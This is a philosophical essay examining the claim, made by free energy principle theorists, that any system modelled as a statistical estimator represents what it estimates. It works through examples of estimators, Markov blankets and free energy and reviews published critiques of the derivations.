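# Does a system that can be modelled as an estimator represent what it estimates?

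## Representation, estimation and the question between them

A mental representation is a state, inside a person, an animal or possibly a machine, that is about something and can be right or wrong about it. Theories differ on what else a state needs to count as a representation. Contemporary discussion usually starts with the Austrian psychologist Franz Brentano, who held in 1874 that a phenomenon is mental because of its "direction toward an object". Cognitive scientists have since used the idea to explain how a rat finds its way through a maze, or how a pedestrian avoids a cab. They posit inner states that stand for the maze or the cab, and computations over those states. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, describes such states as central to cognitive science, though not everyone accepts them.

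A statistical estimator is only a rule that turns data into a value meant to approximate some quantity. The free energy principle is a mathematical framework that describes things with a boundary as if they inferred the causes of what affects them. Some of its theorists hold that a system represents a quantity whenever one can model the system as estimating it. This claim is hard to judge without the fairly exact meanings that "represent" has in philosophy and "estimate" has in statistics.

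### A map and a nerve cell

In a hiking map, the inked paper is the vehicle, the physical thing that does the representing. The content is how the map presents the land, for example as having a footbridge across the river below the mill. Egan (2018), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, ties content to a "satisfaction condition", the condition under which the representation is accurate. If a flood has carried the footbridge away, that condition no longer holds and the map misrepresents that stretch of river, though it is still about it. A blank sheet of paper is not wrong about the footbridge, because it is not about the footbridge.

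Vehicle and content can vary separately. Written directions could place the footbridge below the mill, as the map does, but with quite different marks on the paper. All the map's physical effects, such as reflecting light into a hiker's eye, come from its vehicle.

The content of a map is not very mysterious, because someone makes the map and someone reads it. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, note that a map represents the terrain for an agent who can read it. There is no such reader inside the skull, so the content of brain states is disputed.

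A famous disputed case dates from 1958, when the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this line of research, the cells had not responded to spots of light and dark. Then, after several hours on one cell, they inserted a slide with a black dot into the instrument that projected images into the cat's eye, and the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint shadow cast by the slide's moving edge, not to the dot. Textbooks have called cells like this edge detectors ever since.

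*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that one could equally take the firing of such a cell to represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects in the world, or a small element of visual texture. The right answer depends on how much one requires of a representation, and the paper finds three standards in use across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. By the weakest standard, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so the cell represents all three things at once, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. A stricter standard requires information that bears on the animal's goals, or that comes in a format the rest of the system could readily use. The strictest requires that the state actually affect what the system goes on to do.

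The thin standard has trouble accounting for misrepresentation. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will at first reach to the wrong side of a cup. The obvious explanation is that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is. Yet, as Baker and colleagues observe, it carries just as much information about the cup's position as anyone else's. If representing is only carrying information, nothing in this case counts as a misrepresentation.

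There is decent evidence that the edge cells meet the strict standard. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which monkeys used eye movements to report the orientation they saw. The activity of single cells in the primary visual cortex predicted the reports better than chance, even on trials where the image contained no oriented pattern. That suggests that random fluctuations in the cells were driving what the monkeys saw, which looks much like error. The experiment is weaker evidence about what the cells represent, since a monkey that thought it saw an edge in the image would move its eyes in the same way as one that thought it saw the boundary of an object. The same population of cells also responds to contrast and to the spacing of stripes.

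Martínez reports that cognitive scientists disagree about whether activity in early visual areas is a representation, and Pohl and colleagues report that neuroscientists are highly uncertain about what counts as evidence for one. Responding selectively to something is surely not enough to represent it. Ramstead and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher William Ramsey. Skin darkens with exposure to the sun, but few people would call a tan a representation of the weather.

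### What a theory of content has to do

Philosophers who want a principled way through such cases broadly agree on what it would have to achieve. Egan sets out four demands on a theory of content for cognitive neuroscience, and Ramstead and colleagues work with the same four:

- The theory should fit the way scientists actually attribute contents to the states they study.
- It should leave room for error, so that a state can be about something and get it wrong.
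- It should give states determinate contents, an edge for example rather than an edge or a boundary or a bit of texture.
- It should be naturalistic, which means that it says what gives a state its content without using semantic terms such as "means", "refers" or "is about".

The cell's firing can be wrong only if it has determinate content, so we have to specify that content before we can call any firing a false alarm. Suppose the content were "edge, or boundary, or texture". Then firing at a patch of texture would not be an error, and if the list included everything that makes the cell fire, no firing could be an error.

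The ban on semantic terms is meant to prevent circularity. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, gives the example of John thinking that the sun is bright, and asks which natural facts give his judgement that content rather than some other content or none. An answer that relied on John's understanding of what the sun is would assume what it was supposed to explain.

Martínez adds the constraint that representation runs in one direction. A map represents a valley, but not the other way round. Statistical dependence is symmetric, because if a cell's firing carries information about edges, then edges carry information about the cell's firing. A theory that starts from statistics therefore needs something else to explain the asymmetry of representation.

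A naturalised account tries to meet the demands directly, by explaining in terms of causes, biological functions or the like what makes a state a representation. A deflationary account denies that representing involves any special, substantive relation between a state and what it is about. Egan's version, for instance, treats the vehicles as real physical structures and their contents as a gloss that scientists add for explanatory purposes.

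Anti-representationalists think that some or all cognition needs no states with content. Martínez gives the example of a fielder, who could catch a ball by computing where it will land, but could also run so that the ball appears to move at a constant velocity. The second method needs no inner model of the ball's flight. Some anti-representationalists add that nobody has explained where content could come from in a purely natural world, which they call the hard problem of content.

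### Estimators, good and bad

Statisticians can discuss getting a quantity right or wrong without any of this apparatus. The estimand is the quantity one wants to know. The estimator is the rule that turns data into a value, and the estimate is the value it gives for the data at hand. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 13* define an estimator as "any function of the data". This definition doesn't require the values to be close to the truth, or even to vary with the data. Course notes from Purdue University likewise allow any function to serve as an estimate at first, then use the theory of inference to separate the good ones from the bad.

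Three quantities do most of the sorting. The bias of an estimator is the gap between the truth and the value the estimator gives on average, over imagined repetitions of the data-gathering. Its variance measures how widely the values scatter around their own average. The mean squared error is the average squared distance from the truth, and it combines the other two:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

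Suppose someone wants to know the temperature of a room and takes four readings: 22, 25, 21 and 24 degrees. The thermometer's errors are independent, average out to zero and have a variance of 4, so a typical reading is about two degrees off. The obvious estimator is the mean of the readings, which gives an estimate of 23 degrees. The estimator's bias is zero, and averaging four readings divides the noise variance by four, to 1, so the mean squared error is 1 whatever the true temperature is.

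The rule "answer 20, whatever the readings" is an estimator, because a constant function of the data is still a function of the data. A thermometer painted on a wall with its column at 20 degrees would carry it out. The rule's variance is zero because the answer never changes, so all its error is bias. The squared error is 0 if the room is at 20 degrees and 25 if the room is at 25 degrees.

The constant guess of 20 degrees has no error when the temperature is exactly 20, and no other estimator can improve on that. In this room, the mean of the readings does better only when the true temperature is more than one degree from 20. Randrianarisoa (2026) makes the same comparison in general form in *Elements of Decision Theory*. Usually no estimator is best for every possible true value. The definition alone therefore does not justify preferring the mean. We prefer it because we do not know the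 temperature in advance and want a rule that works reasonably well for many temperatures.

Bayesian estimation makes use of what one does know in advance. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the estimand before the data come in. The likelihood gives the probability of the observed data under each of those values. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one, and this yields the posterior, the distribution over the possible values in the light of the data:

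posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

Suppose rooms in this building are usually at about 20 degrees, and the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 20 and variance 4. If the noise is also normal, so is the posterior, and its mean is a weighted average of the mean reading and the prior mean. The weight on the mean reading is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the variance of the mean reading, which is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The posterior mean is then 0.8 × 23 + 0.2 × 20 = 22.4. The posterior variance is 0.8, down from 4.

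Anyone who needs a single number can report the posterior mean, and this too is a function of the data, so it takes its place beside the other two estimators. Their mean squared errors compare as follows:

| True temperature | Mean of the four readings | Constant guess of 20 | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 21 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 1.64 |

The posterior mean is more accurate than the plain average when the room is near 20 degrees, the temperature the prior favours, and less accurate when the room is unusually warm. A narrower prior would pull the estimate closer to 20. Someone already certain that the room is at 20 degrees would answer 20 whatever the readings, just as the painted thermometer always shows 20.

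### From estimating to representing

An estimate looks like a representation in several ways. The estimate of 23 degrees has a target, the temperature of the room, and something very like a content, that the temperature is 23. It can be wrong in a plain sense, and the size of its error is exactly defined. A posterior looks even more like a state of mind, because it assigns degrees of confidence to many possibilities and changes with the evidence. Statisticians readily call it a belief.

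But the painted thermometer is also an estimator, and it shows 20 whatever the temperature is. It fails even the thinnest standard that Baker and colleagues describe, on which any function of some data represents the data so long as it is not constant. The definition of an estimator also doesn't settle which quantity the number 23 is about. The mean of the four readings also estimates the temperature next door, or tomorrow's temperature, though probably less well and with a different error in each case. In ordinary statistics this does no harm, because the person doing the estimating has decided what they want to know, but nobody has made that decision for a brain cell or a bacterium. This raises the question of whether estimating a quantity is enough to represent it.

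## The claim that every estimator represents, and the argument for it

Maxwell Ramstead, Dalton Sakthivadivel and Karl Friston think that any system that can be modelled as an estimator represents what it estimates. Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, first proposed the free energy principle, and the three defend it in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022). The title refers to critics' charge that users of the principle confuse their model of a system (the map) with the system itself (the territory).

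The paper gives its account of representation in a footnote, and calls the account deflated and naturalised. On this account, any system that can be modelled as statistically estimating a quantity thereby represents that quantity. Because philosophers tend to balk at attributing "beliefs" to a physical system, the paper suggests the word "estimator" instead. It claims that anyone who still resists has no mathematical justification for doing so.

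The phrase "deflated and naturalised" is slightly odd, since philosophers who naturalise representation usually look for the kind of special relation that deflationists deny. It presumably means that statistical estimation is the natural relation, and that representing something requires nothing more.

Changing the wording from "belief" to "estimator" also helps less than one might hope, because free energy theorists already use "belief" in a technical sense. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a probabilistic belief, which is a probability distribution, from the philosopher's kind of belief, which has content that can be true or false. It uses the word only in the first sense. But representation, as most philosophers understand it, requires something like the second, so the footnote needs an argument from the first to the second.

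### The four premises

One can reconstruct that argument in four premises:

1. If a thing is coupled to its surroundings across a boundary, its internal states vary systematically with the external ones.
2. The thing can therefore be modelled as estimating the external states.
3. Whatever can be modelled as an estimator is an estimator.
4. An estimator represents what it estimates.

It follows that everything with a suitable boundary represents its surroundings.

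The boundary in premise 1 is a Markov blanket, a set of states given which the internal and external states are statistically independent. Friston, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2024), in *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, rework much of the 2022 text. They express the link across the blanket as a function σ, which other work on the principle calls the synchronisation map. For any blanket state b,

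σ(average internal state given b) = average external state given b

Suppose a bottle of water stands outdoors and the temperature of its glass serves as the blanket. Whenever the glass is at 16 degrees, the water averages 15 and the air 18. Whenever the glass is at 8 degrees, the water averages 9 and the air 6. In both cases the air's average is twice as far from 12 degrees as the water's, in the same direction. Someone who knew the water's average temperature for a given state of the glass could therefore work out the air's.

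Such a rule provably exists if the system satisfies certain assumptions, but whether a particular bottle or brain satisfies them is an empirical question.

Premise 2 adds very little to this. An estimator is any function of the data, so we can treat the temperature of the glass as the data and the temperature of the air as the estimand. Putting the average temperature of the water through the rule then gives an estimate of the air temperature. Friston and colleagues are fairly open about the modeller's part in this. They write that once we assume that the average external state fixes the distribution of external states, "we have made μ into an estimator", where μ stands for the internal states.

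Premise 3 is a philosophical claim, because it infers what a thing is from how we can describe it, and this kind of inference often fails. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) gives the example of Coulomb's law, which relates the force between two electrons to the distance between them. We could describe an electron as measuring its distance from another electron, calculating the force and applying it, but this would be a strange and probably confusing explanation of what electrons do.

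Premise 4 is also a philosophical claim, since it concerns what it takes to represent something. The painted thermometer is a problem for it. Premise 1 would exclude that case, but premise 4 alone does not, so defenders of premise 4 would have to restrict it to estimators that covary with what they estimate.

A further problem is that the argument needs both philosophical premises to be true in the same sense of "estimator". In the textbook sense, an estimator is just a function of data, and anything whose states follow such a function realises one. Premise 3 is then safe, even for the bottle, but premise 4 has to claim that following such a function is enough to make a state about something. We might instead reserve "estimator" for things that actually carry out an inference, like a person who takes four readings and averages them. That makes premise 4 look much more plausible, but premise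 3 much less so.

Later work by Friston and colleagues makes premise 3 harder to rely on. They now stress that an object can conform to the free energy principle without literally performing inference, and they call the inferential description a "useful explanatory fiction". They still say that one can read an object as a representation of whatever it is coupled to, "albeit of a deflationary, qualified sort". It is not clear that they can hold both views. If the estimating is part of a fiction, then presumably the representing is too, unless something other than estimation supports it. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston explains that "as if" signals a mathematical equivalence that is open to several interpretations. That seems right, but the equivalence alone gives us no reason to adopt one of them over another.

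So the accusation that resistance is mathematically unjustified looks too strong. Someone can accept every equation in this literature and still reject premise 3 or premise 4 without making a mathematical mistake. Defenders of the argument could reply that they define representing as estimating, which would make premise 4 true by definition. But a critic who denies that the bottle represents the air means that the water's temperature is not about the air and cannot be wrong about it, and the new definition doesn't show otherwise.

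Anyone who accepts the first two premises but rejects the conclusion ought to say what else representing requires, and neither scientists nor philosophers agree on an answer.

### Is all estimation Bayesian?

The 2022 paper goes further and claims that whatever estimates the parameters of a probability density performs Bayesian inference "by mathematical definition". This would make estimators look more like believers. Friston and colleagues keep a version of the claim in the later text, where they call parameter estimation "a form of Bayesian inference".

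This is false of estimation in general. Bayesian inference needs a prior, but many standard estimators don't have one. We could average the four thermometer readings and get 23 degrees without assuming anything about how warm rooms usually are. Maximum likelihood estimation, perhaps the most common method, picks the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses, the maximum likelihood estimate of its chance of heads is 0.7. A Bayesian who started with a uniform prior, on which every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, would have a posterior mean of 8/12, or about 0.67.

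The peak of this Bayesian's posterior is at exactly 0.7, so a defender could argue that maximum likelihood is Bayesian inference with a flat prior after all. However, a prior that is flat over the chance of heads is not flat over the odds of heads, so someone has to choose what the prior should be flat over, and the maximum likelihood calculation involves no such choice.

Similarly, in the thermometer example, raising the prior variance from 4 to 400 moves the posterior mean from 22.4 to about 22.99. A wide enough prior brings it as close as we like to the plain average, 23, but no normal prior with a finite variance reproduces the plain average for every possible set of readings. Being able to imitate an estimator with a Bayesian calculation, exactly or approximately, doesn't show that the estimator was performing one.

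A better defence would appeal to the specific estimators in the free energy principle. They estimate the distribution of external states given the blanket state, which we can treat as a posterior. For the bottle, the prior would be how often each air temperature occurs, and the likelihood would be how probable each glass temperature is at a given air temperature. The rule of doubling the distance from 12 degrees therefore gives the mean of a posterior.

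This works because the theorists chose a posterior as the thing to estimate. It does not follow from the definition of parameter estimation. The prior is also a fact about the local weather, and so far we have no reason to think that the bottle uses it.

### Being a representation and having one

"The system represents its environment" could mean that the system is a representation of its environment or that it has one. A scale model of a harbour is a representation of the harbour, but it does not have one in the way that a pilot who knows the channels does. The estimation claim is much more plausible in one sense than in the other.

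Virgo, Biehl and colleagues draw a similar distinction between being a model and having one in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), using terminology from Seth and Tsakiris's *Being a beast machine* (2018). Virgo and colleagues take their example of being a model from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Conant and Ashby meant, roughly, that the regulator behaves like a coarse-grained version of what it regulates. A system has a model when its states encode priors about something else and those priors change as new inputs arrive.

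Both ideas appear in the literature on the free energy principle. When Friston and colleagues write that one can read an object as a representation of whatever it is coupled to, they describe the object as being a representation. The idea of having one is clearer in Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, which separates two probability distributions:

- The generative model is a joint distribution over causes and observations. No state of the brain encodes it, according to the paper. The organism "entails" it, in that its adaptive behaviour brings about the pattern of dependences that the model describes.
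- The recognition model is a distribution over external states, and the organism's internal states do encode its parameters. The authors describe it as the organism's best guess about what is causing its sensations.

The 2019 paper uses this distinction against a kind of representationalism. Some philosophers had argued that generative models are map-like structures in the brain, but the paper argues that under the free energy principle they are not. If that is right, the claim that an organism has representations must rest on the recognition model.

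The philosophy of mind is concerned with whether the rat has a representation, because an inner state that stands for the maze could help explain how the rat gets through it. The rat as a whole may also reflect its surroundings, so that a biologist could infer the climate from its fur, but this does not explain how the rat gets through the maze.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that the system's internal states covary systematically with external ones. This is decent evidence that the internal states could represent the external ones to somebody who knew the rule connecting them. To show that the system has a representation, one would need to show that its internal states are about the external ones for the system itself. Encoding the parameters of a recognition model is not enough, because the water in the bottle does this too. Its average temperature fixes the mean of a distribution over air temperatures,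 once an observer supplies the rule.

Virgo and colleagues see a similar difficulty in their own work. They say their systems have models because the systems' states encode something like priors. But an observer attributes those priors, so they concede that "is a model" might describe their work as well.

### How much the claim covers

The 2022 paper accepts that most things qualify as estimators and therefore represent what they estimate. *On Bayesian Mechanics* similarly says that "all things that exist over some time period" seem to encode a probabilistic representation of their environment.

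They also accept that the environment models the particle (their term for a thing together with its blanket) just as the particle models the environment. This follows naturally from the mathematics, since a Markov blanket separates two sides without determining which one does the estimating. If the water represents the air, the air represents the water by the same reasoning. They would have to give up the constraint that representation runs in one direction, or find a further fact that distinguishes the two sides.

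Baltieri and colleagues extend this kind of modelling even to the Watt governor, a device that controls the speed of a steam engine. The engine turns a spindle with two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous in the 1990s as a model for cognition without representation, because it works without reading the engine's speed and computing a response.

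The paper nonetheless gives the governor a generative model of the engine, in two lines:

observed arm angle = hidden state + noise

rate of change of hidden state = −α × (hidden state − target angle) + noise

From these the authors derive a free energy, which here is mostly a weighted sum of squared prediction errors, and ask how a system would behave if it reduced this quantity. They assume that α is very large, so that the estimate of the hidden state settles on the target angle almost at once. They also tie the precision of the governor's "measurements" to the inertia of the engine's flywheel. With a few more choices of this sort, they recover the standard engineering equation for the engine's speed near equilibrium:

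rate of change of speed = −sin(target angle) × (k/I) × (arm angle − target angle)

Here I is the flywheel's moment of inertia, and k is a constant that relates the height of the balls to the engine's torque. The authors acknowledge that they chose some of these values to make the equations match. They add that one could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

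They draw nearly the opposite lesson from the 2022 paper. They argue that if virtually any system can be described this way, the description may explain little about cognition in particular, and the generative model belongs to the scientist who writes it down. *Living models or life modelled?* raises the same worry, that realism about these models produces far too many of them and makes the notion of a model trivial.

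Friston and colleagues don't see the breadth as a problem. They compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which also applies very widely and is justified by the useful models it generates. As an example, they simulate eight identical cells that start in the same location. Each cell has a generative model based on a target body with a head, a trunk and a tail, and it moves and sends chemical signals in whatever way reduces its free energy. The cells migrate and differentiate into the target form, as if each were working out where in the body it belonged.

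This is a good reason to think the framework helps in modelling self-organisation. It gives little support to premise 4, because the researchers wrote the target body into the equations themselves, and the cells would have moved the same way whether or not anyone described their states as representing that body.

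## How the free energy principle makes internal states into estimates

Free energy theorists have several derivations of premise 1, the claim that internal states vary systematically with external ones, and their assumptions have changed over the years. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021) give one of the clearest in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*. They consider systems at a steady state, where the probability of each possible configuration stays the same over time, and assume that these probabilities form a multidimensional bell curve.

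### From a boundary to an estimate

The derivation starts by dividing the world into external states η, blanket states b and internal states μ. For a bacterium, the internal states could be the chemistry of the cell, and the blanket states its membrane and the protein filaments that let it move. The blanket states form a Markov blanket if

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) × p(μ | b)

Someone who already knows the state of the blanket then learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside.

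Take an invented system with a single number in each group. The blanket state b has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the other two states depend on it:

external state = b + noise of variance 0.5

internal state = 2b + noise of variance 1

The two noise terms are independent of each other and of b. The internal and external states have a correlation of 0.73, but only because both depend on b. Once we fix b, the two states vary only through their independent noise, so b is a Markov blanket.

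The next step is to average each side at a fixed blanket state. Here the average external state is b and the average internal state is 2b. When b is 1, for example, the averages are 1 outside and 2 inside. In this system, the synchronisation map σ therefore halves the internal state:

σ(μ) = μ/2

Not every system with a blanket has such a map. Da Costa and colleagues prove that it exists exactly when any two blanket states with the same average internal state also have the same average external state. A device might have a light sensor and a heat sensor in its blanket, but an interior that responds only to the light sensor. A hot day and a cold day of equal brightness would then produce the same average internal state, and no function can map one state to two different temperatures. The theorists say that in such cases the internal states "do not fully represent external states". By "represent"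 they apparently mean little more than that different average external states come with different average internal states.

The synchronisation map nonetheless exists under weak conditions. In a system with one number in each group, it exists as long as the internal state correlates with the blanket state. In larger systems with randomly chosen couplings, it exists with probability 1 if the blanket has no more dimensions than the interior. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026), a study of spots that grow and divide in a simulated chemical reaction, accordingly treats the blanket as necessary but not sufficient for the inferential reading and lists the map as a separate condition.

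Finally, the theorists centre the recognition model on σ(μ) and give it the same variance that the external state has once we know b. In the invented system, an internal state μ therefore encodes a bell curve with mean μ/2 and variance 0.5. If μ is at its average, 2b, this curve has mean b and variance 0.5, which is the true distribution of external states given the blanket, or the exact posterior in Bayesian terms.

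This result is correct, but it follows from how we defined the recognition model. We took the model's centre and variance from the joint distribution of the whole system, choosing them so that the model would match the posterior at the average internal state.

### Free energy

Variational free energy scores a combination of blanket state, internal state and recognition model:

free energy = surprisal + divergence

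The surprisal is −log p(b, μ), which is large when the system is in an improbable state. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the recognition model is from the posterior. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Statisticians minimise free energy because they can often calculate it when they cannot calculate the posterior itself, and they call the method variational inference.

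For the invented system at b = 1, using natural logarithms, the values are as follows:

| Internal state | Mean of the recognition model | Surprisal | Divergence | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the average) | 1 | 2.34 | 0 | 2.34 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.84 | 0.25 | 3.09 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.34 | 1 | 5.34 |

Da Costa and colleagues prove that in every system in their class, the average internal state has the lowest free energy. They conclude that internal states look as if they perform variational inference. But a statistician who minimises free energy searches for the lowest value, whereas the theorem only establishes where that value is. Of the two terms in free energy, surprisal is lowest at the average because the middle of a bell curve is its most probable point, and divergence is lowest there because of how we defined the recognition model.

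The theorists also track free energy over time in simulated systems that start in an improbable blanket state. Averaged over many runs, it falls almost steadily. They explain that the system drifts back towards its usual states, which have low free energy. This explanation doesn't mention inference. In single runs, free energy falls less steadily. In one run, the system starts close to the point where the recognition model is exact, but a circulating component of its motion carries it to states where the model is inaccurate. The model becomes accurate again only as the system settles down.

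### The average state and the actual state

A system is rarely in its average state. When b is 1, the internal state in our example averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, so a value of 3 would not be unusual. The synchronisation map turns 3 into 1.5, but the average external state for this blanket state is still 1.

The best estimate for someone who could see only the internal state also differs from 1.5. It is the internal state multiplied by its covariance with the external state and divided by its own variance, which gives 3 × 2/5 = 1.2. This is lower than 1.5 because an unusually high internal state is probably high partly by chance. The same correction pulled the posterior mean towards 20 degrees in the thermometer example.

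Over all the states that the system can be in, the rules have these mean squared errors as estimates of the external state:

| Rule | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Halve the average internal state (which gives b) | 0.5 |
| Multiply the actual internal state by 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Halve the actual internal state | 0.75 |
| Always answer 0 | 1.5 |

So the actual internal state carries information about the external state, and halving it gives a decent estimate. However, the recognition model is overconfident when we apply it to actual internal states. Its variance is 0.5, but the average squared difference between its mean and the external state is 0.75.

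Only the average internal state corresponds to the exact posterior, so the posterior may not belong to the interior at all. In this system that average is 2b, which we can calculate from the blanket state b alone. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) argue more generally that if the average internal state is a function of the blanket state, it is unclear why we should say that the internal states, rather than the blanket states, encode the beliefs. The actual internal states can't predict the outside any better than the blanket does, because a blanket by definition makes internal and external states independent once its own state is known.

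I think this objection needs narrowing.

Like the average internal state, the mean of four thermometer readings adds no information to the data, since every estimate is a function of the data. But someone has worked out the mean of the readings and can act on it. A theorist calculates the average internal state over many occasions, and the system may never be in that state.

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) reply to an earlier version of the critique and accept the distinction. They write that the states that carry the beliefs "are not the internal states at any given moment", and that the inferential reading holds only on average. They consider this unremarkable, since neuroscientists routinely average the brain's responses to many presentations of a stimulus.

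But neuroscientists average responses to find a weak signal in noise, while the animal has to act on each individual response. Averaging also removes the random fluctuations that seemed to drive what the monkeys saw in the orientation experiment, and those fluctuations were the best evidence that the edge cells could be in error. If representations are to explain behaviour, the states that actually occur, rather than their average, have to carry the content.

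Defenders of premise 1 can reply that the gap between actual and average internal states may be small. If the internal noise in our example had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, halving the actual internal state would give an error of 0.5025, almost as low as the error from using the blanket itself, though whether brains have so little internal noise is an empirical question.

### Steps that failed in the original argument

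In an earlier version of the theory, which Friston published in 2013, the actual internal states rather than the average state were supposed to encode beliefs. Biehl and colleagues mainly criticise this version, and find several steps in it that do not follow.

The literature had used "Markov blanket" for two different conditions. The first is that internal and external states affect each other only through sensory and active states, with internal states not directly affecting sensory states and external states not directly affecting active states. The second is the statistical independence defined above. Biehl and colleagues show that neither condition implies the other. In one of their counterexamples, which has four variables, the internal and external states never directly affect each other, but their figures imply a correlation of about 0.15 between the two even after we fix the sensory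 and active states.

Da Costa and colleagues describe a system with a perfect statistical blanket in which the internal state drives the external state directly, and more strongly than the blanket state does. A statistical blanket is therefore not much like a membrane, though some blankets may also be real boundaries.

A second problem concerns what Friston called the free energy lemma. According to the lemma, the internal and active states of a system with a blanket move as if they were reducing the free energy of a belief that the internal states encode. Biehl and colleagues construct systems with blankets for which no such belief exists. In other cases a suitable belief does exist, but in the 2013 proof Friston infers that it must equal the posterior, because the divergence between them does not change as the internal and active states change. This does not follow, because a divergence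 can be constant without being zero. Biehl and colleagues show that it can be as large as one likes.

In their reply, Friston and colleagues say that some of these observations are correct but that none undermines the principle. They agree that the two blanket conditions are distinct, restrict the principle to systems that satisfy both, and acknowledge that early papers did not make this explicit. They argue that the size of the divergence does not matter, because if it is the same everywhere, free energy and surprisal have the same slopes and the system moves in the same way. They add that nothing guarantees this uniformity.

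They are right about the movement, but that doesn't establish what the internal states represent. If only the slopes matter, a belief that is badly wrong about the outside can describe the system's movement just as well as an accurate one. The movement is therefore no reason to attribute one content to the internal states rather than the other.

### How many systems qualify

The principle is restricted to systems that meet both conditions, so it matters how common those systems are. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) works this out for a simple class of systems. Each variable decays towards a resting value, receives random noise, and weakly pushes some of the others in proportion to its own value. Internal and external states influence each other only through sensory and active states.

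If the influences are so weak that we can ignore products of them, the statistical blanket holds. At the next level of accuracy, a dependence between inside and outside remains, and its size is proportional to

(effect of sensory on external × effect of sensory on internal) + (effect of active on external × effect of active on internal)

An animal's muscles move things in its surroundings and also affect its nervous system, so we should not expect the second product to be zero. The two products could cancel, but only for special combinations of values.

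The derivation that Aguilera and colleagues examine also requires that no circulating flow couples the different groups of states, which is harder to satisfy. They find that neighbouring groups would have to influence each other equally in both directions, and that active states could not directly affect external states, nor could sensory states directly affect internal ones. That leaves a chain running from external to sensory to active to internal states. Biehl and colleagues had arrived at the same chain and doubted that "sensory" and "active" were still suitable names. Friston and colleagues reply that such chains may be very common where things interact only over short distances, as in a simple cell. But sugar in the water affects a bacterium's receptors much more than the receptors affect the sugar, and Aguilera and colleagues regard such asymmetries as typical of life.

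Aguilera and colleagues find that the synchronisation map exists in many linear systems and does not depend on the blanket. For example, if the two noise terms in the invented system are correlated, b is no longer a Markov blanket. But the average external and internal states at a given b are still b and 2b, so the map still halves the internal state. The internal state now also carries information about the outside that b does not. The covariation in premise 1 therefore does not come from the blanket, which if anything limits how much information the internal state can carry about the outside.

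Aguilera and colleagues also object to how the theory treats movement. The theory connects a system's behaviour with free energy through the system's average flow, which is the average direction of change over all the occasions when the blanket is in a given state. This average can be a poor guide to what the system does. A pendulum passes through its lowest point at top speed, half the time going left and half the time going right, so its average velocity there is zero, as if it hung still. In their simulations, a variable that follows the average flow drifts away from the quantity it is supposed to track. Under weak coupling, they find that the two agree only if there is no noise and the system observes its surroundings without affecting them.

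Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), two proponents of the estimation claim, accept in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* that earlier papers were ambiguous about this flow, though they think Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret surprisal and free energy. In any case, premise 1 can survive the objection because it needs only covariation. The objection defeats the stronger idea that internal states carry out an inference by moving down a slope of free energy, which would have made them estimators in the more demanding sense.

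Heins and Da Costa (2022) give the most constructive reply about how common blankets are, in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*. They agree that limited direct influence does not guarantee a blanket, and they derive the exact conditions under which it does when the steady state is a bell curve. They argue that large systems may often meet these conditions, because if each part interacts only with its neighbours, most of the terms that could spoil the blanket are zero, and the probability that the rest are also zero approaches one as the number of dimensions grows. They leave testing this in realistic systems to future work.

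Conor Heins is also a co-author of a less encouraging study, *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022). It examines two systems that are not linear:

- The first is a pair of coupled Lorenz systems, which are sets of three equations with chaotic behaviour. An earlier paper had found a blanket between them after approximating their states by a bell curve. The new study estimates the actual distribution from ten million simulated trajectories and finds no blanket.
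- The second is a network of six units that switch between two values. When the units influence each other symmetrically, the network reaches equilibrium and has a perfect blanket. When the influences are asymmetric, dependence leaks across the blanket, and over ten thousand random networks it tends to grow with distance from equilibrium.

This is awkward for a theory of living things, which stay alive by keeping away from equilibrium. But both systems have only six variables, so they do not test the suggestion that Markov blankets appear in large systems.

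### From states to histories

In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) define the blanket in terms of paths, the trajectories that states follow over a period, instead of states at a moment. Internal paths must be independent of external paths given the path of the blanket. This later version no longer assumes that the system has a steady state.

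This solves the first problem that Biehl and colleagues raised, because limited direct influence now does give a blanket, at least when the noise in each group of states is independent. The probability of a history is then a product of factors, one for each group at each moment. No factor involves both external and internal states, because neither directly influences the other. So if we hold the blanket's history fixed, the internal and external histories are independent, as long as they were independent at the start.

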